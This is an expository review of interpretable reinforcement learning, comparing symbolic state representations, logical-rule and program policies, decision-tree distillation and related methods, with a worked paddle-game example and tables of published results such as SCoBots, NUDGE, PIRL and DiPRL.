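# Interpretable reinforcement learning: symbolic representations, decision trees, saliency maps and sparse kernel models compared

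## Reinforcement learning agents and the questions asked about them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. It is best known for programs that play games such as Go, chess, poker and StarCraft II, and researchers also use it to train robot controllers. In most of this work, a neural network stores what the agent has learned. The network may play better than any human, but nobody can read its rule for choosing moves directly from it.

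Interpretable reinforcement learning tries to make agents' decisions understandable to people. Some of its methods produce agents whose rules people can read, and others explain an agent that stays unreadable. Symbolic methods describe the world and the agent's behaviour using symbols, such as named objects and if-then rules. Other methods replace the agent's neural network with a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. Saliency maps mark the parts of the input that most affect the agent's choice, and sparse kernel models represent what the agent has learned by comparing situations with a small set of remembered ones. Researchers have tested all four approaches mainly on games and simulated control tasks, so their findings may not apply in hospitals or on roads.

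### The paddle example

This section introduces the vocabulary with an invented game. A ball falls across a field 30 units wide, and a paddle slides along the bottom to catch it. The ball is now at x = 18 and height y = 9, with velocity (1, -1.5), so each step moves it 1 unit right and 1.5 units down. The paddle is centred at x = 12 and extends 4 units to either side. On each step it can move 2 units left, move 2 units right, or stay.

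The ball lands at x = 24 after six steps. To catch it, the paddle's centre must then be strictly between 20 and 28, because a ball that only touches the edge counts as a miss. Moving right six times brings the centre to 24, and staying for one step before moving right five times brings it to 22. Moving left once and then right five times brings it only to 20. The paddle can therefore still catch the ball if it first moves right or stays, but not if it first moves left.

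Researchers write such a problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. The state is the description of the situation that the agent receives, here five numbers: the ball's two coordinates, its two velocities and the paddle's position. A single still picture would not be enough, because it doesn't show which way the ball is moving. An MDP also has a set of actions, a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function, which gives the agent a number after each step. In this example, the reward is 1 for a catch and 0 for everything else. Finally, a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

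A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. With γ = 0.9 and perfect play afterwards, moving right has a Q-value of 0.9⁵, about 0.59, because the reward arrives on the sixth step. Staying has the same Q-value, and moving left has a Q-value of 0. The agent therefore has no reward-based reason to prefer moving right to staying, unless the paddle sometimes slips, because moving right leaves one step to spare and staying leaves none.

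Q-learning, a common algorithm, begins with arbitrary Q-values and corrects them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ possible there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose every Q-value starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The first catch changes only the Q-value of the final step, from 0 to 0.5. When the agent passes through the same states again, the Q-value of the step before it rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Over many games, the Q-values of earlier steps also rise, back to the step where the ball was at height 9.

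This delay is much of why explaining an agent differs from explaining, say, an image classifier. A classifier's decision is over once it has given a label, whereas the agent's reason for moving right lies six steps ahead. Bekkemoen (2023) points out in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* that an agent's decisions have short-term and long-term consequences, and that understanding the agent requires understanding those too.

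### Why the network is hard to read

A table of Q-values works only when there are few states. With images or continuous numbers as input, the table would be far too large, so a neural network computes the Q-values or the choice of action from the state instead. Even for the paddle game, a modest network with five inputs, two layers of 64 units and three outputs has 4,739 adjustable numbers. Anyone can print these numbers, but no single one represents "the ball will land to the right of the paddle". If the network computes this at all, it uses many of them at once.

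There may well be no such computation. A person could write a good policy in one line that calculates where the ball will land (18 + 9/1.5 = 24) and moves the paddle there. A network might instead have learned to follow the ball's current position, and it would also move right, because the ball at 18 is to the right of the paddle at 12. If the ball were drifting left at the same speed, it would land at x = 12, and the first policy would keep the paddle still while the second would still move it right. We can't tell from the original move which policy the network has learned.

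The score may not reveal it either, and can leave out things that people care about. According to Bekkemoen, explanations are needed because training maximises the return, and designers often can't include the consequences of real-world failures in the reward.

### Readable policies, explanations and fidelity

There are two broad ways to make an agent understandable. Intrinsic interpretability means that people can read the policy itself, as with a small decision tree. Researchers produce a post-hoc explanation separately, for a policy that stays unreadable. It is unsettled how small a tree must be to count as readable, and *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) lists how to measure interpretability without user studies among the field's open questions.

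The same decision tree can be an agent's policy or only a description of it. In distillation, researchers train a simpler model, such as a tree, to reproduce the choices of a neural policy, called the teacher. If they then let the tree control the paddle, the tree is the policy, and reading it shows how the agent chooses its actions. If the teacher keeps control, the tree only describes the teacher and may be wrong. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) make this point about several methods in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. For example, some researchers convert a network with internal memory into a finite-state machine, a diagram of a few states with arrows between them. Milani and colleagues note that the agent may act as if it followed the diagram, but internally it does something else.

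The term "intrinsic explainability" is easy to confuse with intrinsic interpretability. Bekkemoen uses it for agents that designers modify before training to produce explanations, for instance by adding an attention mechanism, which weights parts of the input. Such an agent can still be entirely a neural network, in which case it is not intrinsically interpretable in the sense used above.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as moving right when the ball is at (18, 9), while a global explanation covers the whole policy.

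Fidelity is how closely an explanation or copy matches what the original policy does. For a distilled copy, the usual measure is the share of states in which copy and teacher choose the same action. This measure counts all disagreements equally, so a copy that scores 98% may still make serious errors. When the teacher moves right to reach a ball, a copy that stays still has a chance of reaching it, but one that moves left has already lost it. Fidelity also depends on which states are used to measure it. A copy learns from the states that the teacher visited, and Milani and colleagues warn that the copy may not generalize to new states.

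An explanation without fidelity can be merely plausible. Milani and colleagues give the example of systems that learn to produce verbal explanations from pairs of actions and explanations supplied by people. Their explanations reflect how a human would justify the action. They may raise a user's trust in the agent, but that trust has no basis in how the agent decides.

### What people ask

Five questions cover most of what people want to know about an agent.

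- Why did the agent take this action? The paddle moved right, and someone wants to know which of the five numbers in the state led to that, or why the agent didn't stay, which would have done as well.
- What would have changed the action? For a policy that heads for the landing point, a ball drifting left at 1 unit a step would have been enough.
- What will the agent do elsewhere, for instance with a faster ball, or with one that comes down close to the wall?
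- Which experience matters? The high Q-value for moving right rests on something that happened in earlier games.
- Does a property always hold? One might want to be sure that the paddle never makes a move that puts a catchable ball out of reach. A thousand clean games make this likely. Only an argument that covers every state can establish it, while a single counterexample refutes it.

Bekkemoen lists six questions: how the agent works, what it did or will do, why it did something, why it didn't do something else, what it would do if something happened, and how to get it to do a particular thing. These are finer divisions of the first three questions above. The other two come from other sources. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, by Baier, Keane and colleagues, includes influential training data among the things that may need explaining. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement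 Learning*, by Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2024), gives safety and verifiability as reasons to inspect a policy before deploying it.

The question about experience has two readings that are easily confused. One is which past events caused the present Q-values. Milani and colleagues describe work by Gottesman and colleagues that addresses this by finding the training steps whose removal would change the Q-value estimates most. The other is which stored situations a model now uses to represent its values. A stored situation can be useful for computing a Q-value even if it wasn't pivotal in the agent's training.

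"Why" questions also need careful answers. Milani and colleagues object to causal language in explanations from methods that have found only a correlation. Even a correct list of influential features can miss what the person wanted to know because, as Baier and colleagues observe, it doesn't show how the action serves the agent's long-term objective. For the paddle, "The ball's horizontal velocity mattered" may be true, but it leaves out the catch at x = 24.

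### How surveys divide the field

Milani, Topin and colleagues sort explanations by the part of reinforcement learning they concern. The 2024 journal version of their paper, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, has the same three categories as the 2022 preprint.

The feature importance category covers explanations of a single action in terms of the features of the current state. The preprint includes three kinds of work in this category: learning a readable policy directly, converting a neural policy into a readable one, and generating an explanation, such as a saliency map, for each action.

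The category "learning process and MDP" covers explanations that draw on past experience or on parts of the MDP. For example, a designer might split the reward into one term for catching the ball and another for the effort of moving. Each Q-value then splits into the same two terms, which makes the trade-off visible. These methods usually need extra information or learning during training, so they are hard to apply to an agent that has already been trained.

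Policy-level explanations summarise long-term behaviour. Amir and Amir, for example, choose which moments to show a user partly by the gap between a state's highest and lowest Q-values. The paddle situation would score 0.59, since one of the three actions forfeits all the reward. A state where every action still allows a catch on the same step would score 0.

Symbolic policies, decision trees and saliency maps belong to the feature importance category. Sparse kernel models, which use remembered situations, belong to the learning process category. None of the four families belongs to the policy-level category, although some policy-level summaries use symbols, such as a graph of the conditions an agent must satisfy to reach a goal.

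Milani and colleagues group decision trees with saliency maps, although a tree sets out an entire policy and a saliency map concerns one decision at a time. Their reason is that a tree explains each action by the features it tests and doesn't summarise plans or subtasks. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), a review of more than 250 papers, instead classifies methods first by what they explain (the policy, a sequence of steps or a single action) and then by how they explain it. It places readable policies under "policy", because the policy is the main product and the reason for any single action follows from it.

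| Family | Milani and colleagues | Saulières |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | Feature importance | Policy: readable policies; states made of objects and relations count as a human-readable MDP |
| Decision trees | Feature importance | Policy: readable policies |
| Saliency maps | Feature importance | Single action |
| Remembered situations | Learning process and MDP | Policy: summary by critical states |

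Saulières's arrangement is probably more useful for a reader choosing a method, since it separates decision trees, which anyone can follow in a new state, from saliency maps, which must be generated again for each state. Milani and colleagues' arrangement shows more clearly what a tree lacks. Bekkemoen makes the same criticism of all readable policies, which map the current state to an action but don't show, when inspected, what the agent's choices will lead to.

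The research Saulières reviews is also uneven. The review lists 27 works on decision trees, four of which were not aimed at interpretability. Only three works summarise learning through the states that affected training most, the group that includes the remembered situations.

Researchers have not agreed on a standard scheme. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses feature, state, dataset and model levels. Glanois and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for a property of the model itself and call post-hoc work "explainability", which leaves saliency maps outside their main subject. They divide interpretability into readable inputs, readable models of transitions and rewards, and readable decision-making.

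The inputs are listed separately because they affect whether a person can understand the agent. A decision tree that tests the brightness of individual pixels has a readable form, but its tests mean nothing to a reader. Bekkemoen reports that the studies of inherently readable agents all used states with a few features that already made sense to people. For images, someone has to design such features by hand or use a neural network to extract them, and that network is itself a black box.

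## Describing states as objects, relations and concepts

An agent that plays a game from the screen receives thousands of pixel values, and even a simple policy based on them would mean little to a reader. Some researchers therefore convert the input into a symbolic state, which describes named objects, their properties and the relations between them.

The building blocks are predicates, named properties or relations that are true or false. The paddle situation could become:

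- falling(ball)
- moving_right(ball)
- right_of(ball, paddle)

Many systems also keep some numbers, such as distance_x(ball, paddle) = 6. These facts provide the terms for describing a decision, but they don't determine which action a policy chooses. The same list could be used by a policy that follows the ball, one that heads for the landing point, or a neural network that nobody can interpret.

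### Relational reinforcement learning

Relational reinforcement learning, which dates from the late 1990s, combines reinforcement learning with inductive logic programming, a way of learning logical rules from examples. Its classic test is the blocks world, where an agent stacks blocks on a table without knowing in advance what its moves will do.

Suppose blocks a and b stand on the table, block c sits on a, and the goal is on(a, b). The state is on(c, a), on(a, table), on(b, table), clear(c) and clear(b), where "clear" means that nothing is on top. A table of Q-values would need an entry for every possible move in every arrangement. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, and ten blocks in almost 59 million.

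A logical regression tree can replace this table. It works like a decision tree, but it tests a state together with a possible action and ends in a Q-value. As the agent plays, it collects examples, each containing a state, an action and the current Q-value estimate. The learning algorithm then looks for logical tests that separate high Q-values from low ones.

These tests can contain variables. If the goal is on(A, B), where A and B stand for whichever blocks the goal specifies, one test might check whether both are clear and the action moves A onto B. Another might check whether some clear block X is above A and the action moves X to the table. Neither test refers to a particular block or the number of blocks, so the same tree works for three blocks or thirty.

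The Q-values generalize to taller towers less well than the tests do. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, removing the only block on top of a has a Q-value of 0.9, while removing the first of five has one of 0.59. A tree trained only on short towers will get the value for the five-block tower wrong, but it may still rank the moves correctly, which is enough for the agent to choose one.

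Saulières places relational reinforcement learning among fields motivated mainly by performance and generalisation, though people can also use the relations to explain behaviour. In the blocks world, the predicates are given and always correct, but an agent that sees only a screen needs some other way to obtain them.

### From pixels to objects

Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016), in *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, built a system that finds objects for itself. In their game, the agent moves a plus sign around the screen, gaining a point for each cross it reaches and losing one for each circle. The system has three stages:

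1. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce images from a compressed version, trains on 5,000 random screens. The system treats the places where the network responds most strongly as objects, and groups objects with similar responses into types.
2. The system matches objects from one frame to the next, using their distance, their types and their number of neighbours.
3. It records how the relative positions of nearby objects change, and learns a separate table of Q-values for each pair of types, such as plus sign and cross.

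To choose a move, the system adds up the Q-values for each action from all the tables that apply and takes the action with the highest total. A reader can therefore trace a move back to particular tables, such as the one for plus signs and crosses.

When the objects started in random places, about 70% of those the symbolic agent collected were crosses. A deep Q-network (DQN), a standard neural agent, stayed at chance, about 50%. On a fixed grid, the DQN reached 100%, while the symbolic agent reached only 70%. Garnelo and colleagues had limited their system to relations between nearby objects. This speeds up learning, but the agent can settle on a policy that isn't the best overall, or get stuck among circles. The images were also very easy, with three shapes on a plain background.

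Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let a neural network learn the relations instead. Their network divides the image into a grid and treats each cell as an entity, whether or not it contains an object. From each entity the network computes three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The attention that entity i pays to entity j is

w(i, j) = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

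where d is the length of the key vectors and the softmax makes the weights for each i add up to 1. Entity i then receives the sum of all the value vectors, weighted by w(i, j).

Zambaldi and colleagues trained agents with and without attention on Box-World, a puzzle in which the agent must open locked boxes in the right order to reach a gem. The training puzzles had up to four boxes on the path to the gem. On puzzles with six, eight and ten boxes, the agent with attention solved more than 88%, while the agent without it solved 5% of the six-box puzzles and none of the longer ones. One set of attention weights linked each key mostly to the locks it could open.

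In a symbolic state, a predicate such as unlocks(key, lock) is defined before the policy uses it, but here the researchers supplied the word "unlocks" after looking at the weights. A weight shows how strongly one cell draws on another, but not what information passes between them or what the later layers do with it. For example, another set of weights linked keys to the agent's position, and Zambaldi and colleagues could only suggest that this might help with navigation. Still, the network's success on longer puzzles suggests that it learned something general about keys and locks.

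### Concept bottleneck agents

For Atari video games, a standard test for reinforcement learning, researchers can avoid the vision problem. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) extends the usual Atari software to also supply a list of the objects on the screen. It reads them from the console's memory, so the list is almost perfect. This makes it easier to study the stages after object detection, but the results depend on much better perception than an agent would normally have.

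Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used these lists to build Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. A concept bottleneck model first computes concepts that people can understand, and then bases its output on those concepts alone. SCoBots do this in several stages:

1. Objects: the agent receives each object's class, size, colour, orientation, and current and previous positions.
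2. Relations: functions written by people turn these properties into distances, speeds and other relations.
3. Selected concepts: an expert can remove concepts that don't matter, such as colours in Pong.
4. Action: a small neural network learns to choose actions from the remaining concepts, and a decision tree then learns to copy the network and plays in its place.

In one state of a skiing game, for example, the tree selected the action "right" because the left flag was more than 15 pixels away horizontally. Reading the tree also revealed that a Pong agent was succeeding for the wrong reason. Other researchers use logical rules or programs instead of a decision tree for the last stage, and build them on the same kind of symbols.

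On nine Atari games, SCoBots scored about as well as or better than standard agents that play from pixels. But they had expert help, including extra rewards in some games. In the skiing game, SCoBots without this help did worse than random play. The results show that an agent can play well with a concept bottleneck, but not that the bottleneck itself improves play.

Delfosse and colleagues also removed the relations, leaving only the object properties. This lowered the tree's scores on six of the nine games, but made a significant difference to the neural network on only one. The network can compute relations internally, including ones that nobody has named, while each test in the tree compares a single feature with a fixed number. In the paddle game, a single test can check whether distance_x(ball, paddle) is greater than 0. With only the two positions, the tree needs many more tests to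 determine whether the ball is to the right of the paddle.

### Where the concepts come from

People chose at least the kinds of relation to use in all of these agents except Zambaldi and colleagues'. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) lets the user supply the concepts and leaves the agent unchanged, so it is a post-hoc method. For each concept, such as "skull on the left", a classifier learns to detect whether it holds in a given state. The user can then ask why the agent didn't follow some other plan.

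One of their examples comes from the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent jumps over a skull to reach a key. The user asks why it didn't walk left instead. The system looks for a missing precondition, something that must be true for the action to work. It starts with every concept that is absent in the state where walking left fails. It then samples nearby states where walking left works, and rules out any concept that is absent in one of them. Suppose the candidates are "holding a torch" and "no skull on the left". If the agent can walk left elsewhere without a torch, only "no skull on the left" remains, and the system gives that as the explanation.

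If an alternative plan also works but costs more, the system looks for concepts that explain the cost. For example, attacking when a skull is on the left costs at least 500, while the entire original plan costs 20.

If no candidate survives, the system reports that the user's list of concepts is incomplete. An irrelevant concept can survive if the system samples too few states, so Sreedharan and colleagues calculate a confidence level and withhold explanations whose confidence falls below a threshold. The explanation shows why the alternative is worse according to the agent's model of the game, but not how the agent arrived at its own plan.

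Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can now propose the concepts. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents a system called iTRACE that works as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives a short description of the task and some example images, and lists the features that matter. For the skiing game, it chose the positions of the next gate, the nearest tree and the skier, and the skier's horizontal speed.
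2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes code to calculate these features, using a separate model that divides each image into regions.
3. Because this process is about 20,000 times too slow for training, a small neural network learns to produce the same features directly from the image.
4. A decision tree learns to choose actions from the features through reinforcement learning.

In the skiing game, a simple grid world, and a driving simulation, the tree scored almost as well as a neural agent that used pixels. The researchers didn't measure whether people found the tree easier to understand. Someone still had to write the task descriptions and adapt part of the code for speed.

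The small network agreed with the generated code more than 95% of the time on most of the yes-or-no features. This doesn't show that it describes the game correctly, because if the code mistakes a decoration for the skier, a network that makes the same mistake is still scored as correct. Some of the labelled example images did contain this kind of error, although the code generated from them worked well on most features. Both language models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

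### When the description is wrong or incomplete

An extraction error can make an explanation wrong about the environment even when it accurately describes the policy. Suppose an extractor correctly places the ball at x = 18 but records its previous position as 19 when it was really 17. The ball then appears to be moving left, with a landing point of 12 instead of 24. If the paddle is already at 12, a policy that moves it to the predicted landing point will keep it still. "The paddle stayed because the ball will land at 12" accurately explains the policy's action, even though the ball will land at 24.

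Delfosse and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by hiding 5% of objects and shifting positions at random, typically by a few pixels. Agents learned about as well with this noise as without it in every game except Kangaroo. These agents were the neural versions, so the result doesn't show that the readable trees would cope equally well.

In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) replaced the objects read from memory with a vision system trained without labels to find objects. They trained neural networks on the resulting concepts and converted them into if-then rules. The table gives average scores over five test games for the two-layer networks and the rules derived from them. The maximum score is 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing.

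| Policy and source of objects | Pong, selected concepts | Boxing, all concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Network, objects from memory | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Network, objects from the vision system | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, objects from memory | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Rules, objects from the vision system | 14.4 | 51.8 |

In Pong, the vision system made little difference. In Boxing, it lowered the network's score by 28 points, and the score fell by another 13 when the network was converted to rules. With accurate objects, the same conversion lowered the score by less than 2 points, so errors at one stage can make the next stage work less well. The vision system did worst in the skiing game, where it classified many trees as the player. Grandien and colleagues didn't train an agent on that game, partly because its rewards come late.

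The rules were also hard to read. There were many, their conditions were long, and several could apply at once and recommend different actions. Giving the concepts clear names wasn't enough to make the policy understandable.

Even perfect perception can't make up for a missing concept. Suppose the paddle is centred at 12 and the agent knows only that the ball is falling, moving left and to the right of the paddle. If the ball is at x = 18 and will land on the next step at 17, the paddle must move right. If the ball is at 13, moving left at 3 units a step, and will land in two steps at 7, moving right will miss it. The agent knows the same facts in both cases, so a deterministic policy will choose the same action and fail in at least one of them. Adding the landing point as a concept would solve the problem.

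Removing concepts can make a policy easier to learn and read, but a poor selection can leave out information the policy needs. In Boxing, with accurate objects, Grandien and colleagues' one-layer network scored 97.0 using all the concepts but only 47.4 using a smaller set. In Pong, the rules from the two-layer network scored 4.8 with all the concepts and 15.0 with the smaller set.

Sometimes the missing concept describes the layout of the environment rather than a property of any object. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a ghost may be a few pixels away but on the other side of a wall, so straight-line distance is a poor guide to the danger. Delfosse and colleagues say SCoBots would need new concepts for mazes, and suggest a path-finding algorithm could supply them.

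## Policies written as logical rules, formulas and programs

An agent that receives named objects and relations can still use a neural network as the policy that turns them into an action. Researchers can also write the policy itself in symbols, as logical rules, a formula or a short program, which makes it intrinsically interpretable.

In the paddle game, a simple policy moves towards the ball:

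- move_right(paddle) :- right_of(ball, paddle)
- move_left(paddle) :- left_of(ball, paddle)

The symbol ":-" means "if". The paddle stays where it is when neither condition holds. In the original situation, with the ball at x = 18 and drifting right, the paddle follows these rules, moves right six times and catches the ball.

Now suppose the ball is at x = 24 and height 9, and moves 3 units left per step. It will land at x = 6 after six steps, and a paddle at x = 12 can catch it by moving left twice. The rules instead move the paddle right for three steps, while the ball is still to its right, and then left for three. The paddle ends up back at x = 12 and misses the ball, because its left edge is at x = 8.

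Better rules use the landing point:

- move_right(paddle) :- lands_right_of(ball, paddle)
- move_left(paddle) :- lands_left_of(ball, paddle)

These catch the ball in both situations. The two policies are equally easy to read, so readability doesn't make a policy good. But someone who reads the first can spot its flaw before the paddle misses a ball.

### Learning logical rules from reward

Neural networks learn through many small adjustments to numbers. A rule is either in the policy or not, which leaves nothing to adjust gradually. Jiang and Luo (2019), in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by giving each candidate rule a weight. Their system, NLRL, works as follows:

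1. Templates fix the general form of the rules, such as the number of variables, and the system generates every candidate that fits.
2. Each fact has a value between 0 and 1, which represents confidence that it is true.
3. The candidates for the same place in the policy share a total weight of 1.
4. The system applies all the candidates at once. Each one adds to the value of its conclusion, in proportion to its weight and to how true its conditions are. The system repeats this step several times, so that one rule's conclusion can be another rule's condition.
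5. The values of the actions become probabilities. If they add up to more than 1, the system scales them down, and if they add up to less, it shares the remainder equally among the actions.
6. The agent plays, and a policy gradient algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely.

Suppose the two paddle policies above are the candidate rules, each with a weight of 0.5. For the fast ball, the landing-point rule selects left and the other selects right, so each action has a probability of 0.5. Moving left catches the ball more often, so training raises the weight of the landing-point rule. Once that weight reaches 0.9, the paddle moves left 90% of the time. If training included only slow balls that both policies catch, the two rules would earn similar rewards, and training would do little to favor either one.

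Jiang and Luo trained NLRL on blocks-world tasks with four blocks. On the task of taking apart a tower, it scored 0.937 out of a possible 0.940. With seven blocks and no further training, it scored 0.868 out of a possible 0.880. A small neural network scored 0.940 with four blocks but never finished the task with five or more.

The test was hard for the network because it had trained on a single starting arrangement and received the blocks' positions on a grid, while NLRL received relations such as on(a, b), which apply to any number of blocks. In a windy version of a grid-walking task, the network did better than NLRL from new starting squares but much worse on larger grids.

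Reading the learned rules revealed some flaws. In the stacking task, the main rule moves a block from the floor to the top of a column at least two blocks high. Every training game starts with all the blocks on the floor, so the agent has to move at random until it makes such a column. NLRL also invents its own predicates, with names like "pred1", and people have to work out what they mean. Jiang and Luo found no meaningful interpretation of pred1.

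### Using a neural network to find candidate rules

The number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the number of objects and relations, so generating all of them is practical only in simple environments. Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, use a trained neural agent to narrow the search. Their system, NUDGE, starts with a very general rule for each action and adds one condition at a time. It compares the actions each new rule selects with the neural agent's choices in recorded states and keeps the rules that match best.

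NUDGE then gives these rules random weights and trains the weights on reward. Leaving out the step size, the update is

w ← w + δ ∇ log π(a | s), where δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and V is a neural network's estimate of a state's value. If an action turns out better than V predicted, δ is positive and the rules that supported the action gain weight. The network that computes V is needed only for training. The neural agent only helps find candidate rules, so the final policy doesn't have to copy it.

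In one test game, the agent must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. One rule NUDGE learned moves the agent right if it doesn't have the key and the key is to its right. Another makes it jump if the enemy is close. In a larger version with five enemies, NUDGE scored 3.60 without retraining, while a neural agent scored −20.88, not much better than random play.

People can also edit the rules. In another game, the agent controls a fish that must eat smaller fish and avoid bigger ones. The researchers changed the task to eating green fish and avoiding red ones, and replaced the policy's size predicate with one for colour. The edited policy scored 3.26. The neural agent, which had no information about the change, scored −0.37. The comparison is therefore better evidence that rules are convenient to edit than that they generalize well.

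A NUDGE agent's actions depend on the weights given to its rules as well as the rules themselves. In a game about opening chests, the agent scored 5.66 with its learned weights. With the same rules but every weight set to 1, it scored 0.51, about the same as random play. Predicates such as "close by" also have values between 0 and 1, so predicting an action can require a calculation.

*BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) combines logical rules with a neural policy:

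π(a | s) = β(s) π_neural(a | s) + (1 − β(s)) π_logic(a | s)

The network's weight in the blend, β(s), depends on the state, so rules can guide the agent to a goal while the network handles quick reactions, such as dodging an enemy. The rules explain an action well only when β(s) is small. If it is 0.8, the network's action probabilities get 80% of the weight and the rules' get 20%.

### Searching for a short formula

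The landing-point policy can also be a single formula:

d = x − v_x · y / v_y − p

Here x and y are the ball's coordinates, v_x and v_y are its velocities, and p is the paddle's position. The paddle moves right if d is positive and left if it is negative. In the original situation d is 12, and with the fast ball it is −6.

The formula is short, but finding it by trial and error would be slow. It uses five variables and four arithmetic operations. Those five variables and the operations +, −, × and ÷ can be combined in 4,000 ways to write a formula with three variable slots. With five slots, there are 11.2 million ways, though many are equivalent.

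*Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (Landajuela et al., 2021) uses a neural network to guide such a search. The network generates formulas one symbol at a time, and the system tries each formula as a policy. It then trains the network to generate more formulas like the highest-scoring ones. For robots that need several outputs at once, the search starts with a neural policy and replaces its outputs with formulas one by one. The finished formulas run without a neural network.

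Even a short formula can be hard to interpret. In CartPole, a simulated task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, found a policy that gets the maximum score with one test. It pushes left if

−0.16 − 0.31 · position − 2.1 · velocity − 6.6 · angle − 2.3 · angular velocity > 0

and right otherwise. Anyone can calculate the action, and the signs make sense: if the pole leans right, the cart moves right to get under it. It is tempting to conclude that the angle matters most because 6.6 is the largest coefficient. But the four quantities have different units and ranges, so their coefficients can't be compared directly.

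### Finding a program close to a neural teacher

A program can combine formulas with if-then choices and use past observations. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) used programs to drive a simulated racing car. Their framework, PIRL, requires a person to write a sketch, a grammar that limits which programs the search can consider. For the car, the sketch allowed if-then choices between PID controllers. PID controllers are standard in engineering and set an output according to the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing.

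The search then works as follows:

1. Train a neural teacher and record its actions during a lap.
2. Fit several programs to these actions, and start with the one that earns the most reward.
3. Drive a lap with the current program, and record what the teacher would have done in each situation.
4. Generate programs with a similar structure, tune their numbers, and choose the one whose outputs are closest to the teacher's in all the recorded situations.
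5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

Small changes to a program can change its reward unpredictably, so closeness to the teacher is a better guide for the search than reward. Step 3 is needed because a program that strays from the teacher's path reaches situations that don't occur in the teacher's laps. Without this step, the search found no program that could complete a lap.

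One of the resulting programs controls acceleration using only two of the 29 available sensors. Its target engine speed is 0.44 on the sensor's scale if the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. The table shows average lap times, in minutes and seconds, on an easier track (CG-Speedway-1) and a harder one (Aalborg).

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
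| Program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program without if-then choices | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program found without a teacher | 2:07.09 | None within 12 hours |

The program was 13% slower than its teacher on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one. The if-then choices made almost no difference on the easier track, so most of the program's performance there came from the PID controllers.

However, the program was more robust than its teacher. When Verma and colleagues tested both on four unfamiliar tracks, the program completed all four and the teacher crashed on every one. When they blocked the program's two main sensors half the time on the easier track, it drove 1,976 metres before crashing, and the teacher drove 21. Its steering was also much smoother. Slower driving may explain part of this, and the PID controllers bring in engineering knowledge that the teacher didn't have. The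 results support using a well-designed sketch, but don't show that programs are more robust in general.

### Turning a relaxed program into a readable one

An earlier method, π-PRL, learns programs from reward, without a teacher. It trains a mixture of programs of different lengths, with gradual if-then tests that let both branches contribute to the action. After training, it keeps only the most likely program and makes its tests strict.

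This can throw away much of what the agent learned. Suppose the mixture gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to programs with one, two and three tests. Keeping the first discards 60% of the mixture. Hu and colleagues show that removing branches changes the expected return by

1/(1 − γ) × the average of m(Q_keep − Q_del)

where m is the discarded share, and Q_keep and Q_del are the average Q-values of the parts that gain probability and the parts that are lost. The average is over the states that the final program visits.

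Their method, DiPRL, makes m small before training ends. It penalises the mixture's entropy, H = −Σ p_d log p_d, where p_d is the probability of length d. H is 0 when one length has all the probability, and m can never exceed H. In the example above, H is 1.08. If the probabilities become 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, H falls to 0.11, and only 2% of the mixture is lost. The penalty grows while H is above a small target, which lets the system try different lengths early in training.

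The table shows average scores over three training runs. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The other two tasks involve simulated robots. PPO is a common algorithm for training neural agents. VIPER trains a decision tree to imitate a neural agent, here the PPO agent.

| Policy | DoorKey | HalfCheetah Hurdle | Ant CrossMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (neural network) | 0.97 | −780 | −657 |
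| VIPER (tree copied from PPO) | 0.55 | −1,107 | −997 |
| π-PRL, relaxed | 0.63 | 250 | 363 |
| π-PRL, made discrete | 0.32 | −849 | −506 |
| π-PRL, after further training | 0.66 | −444 | −224 |
| DiPRL | 0.95 | 724 | 220 |

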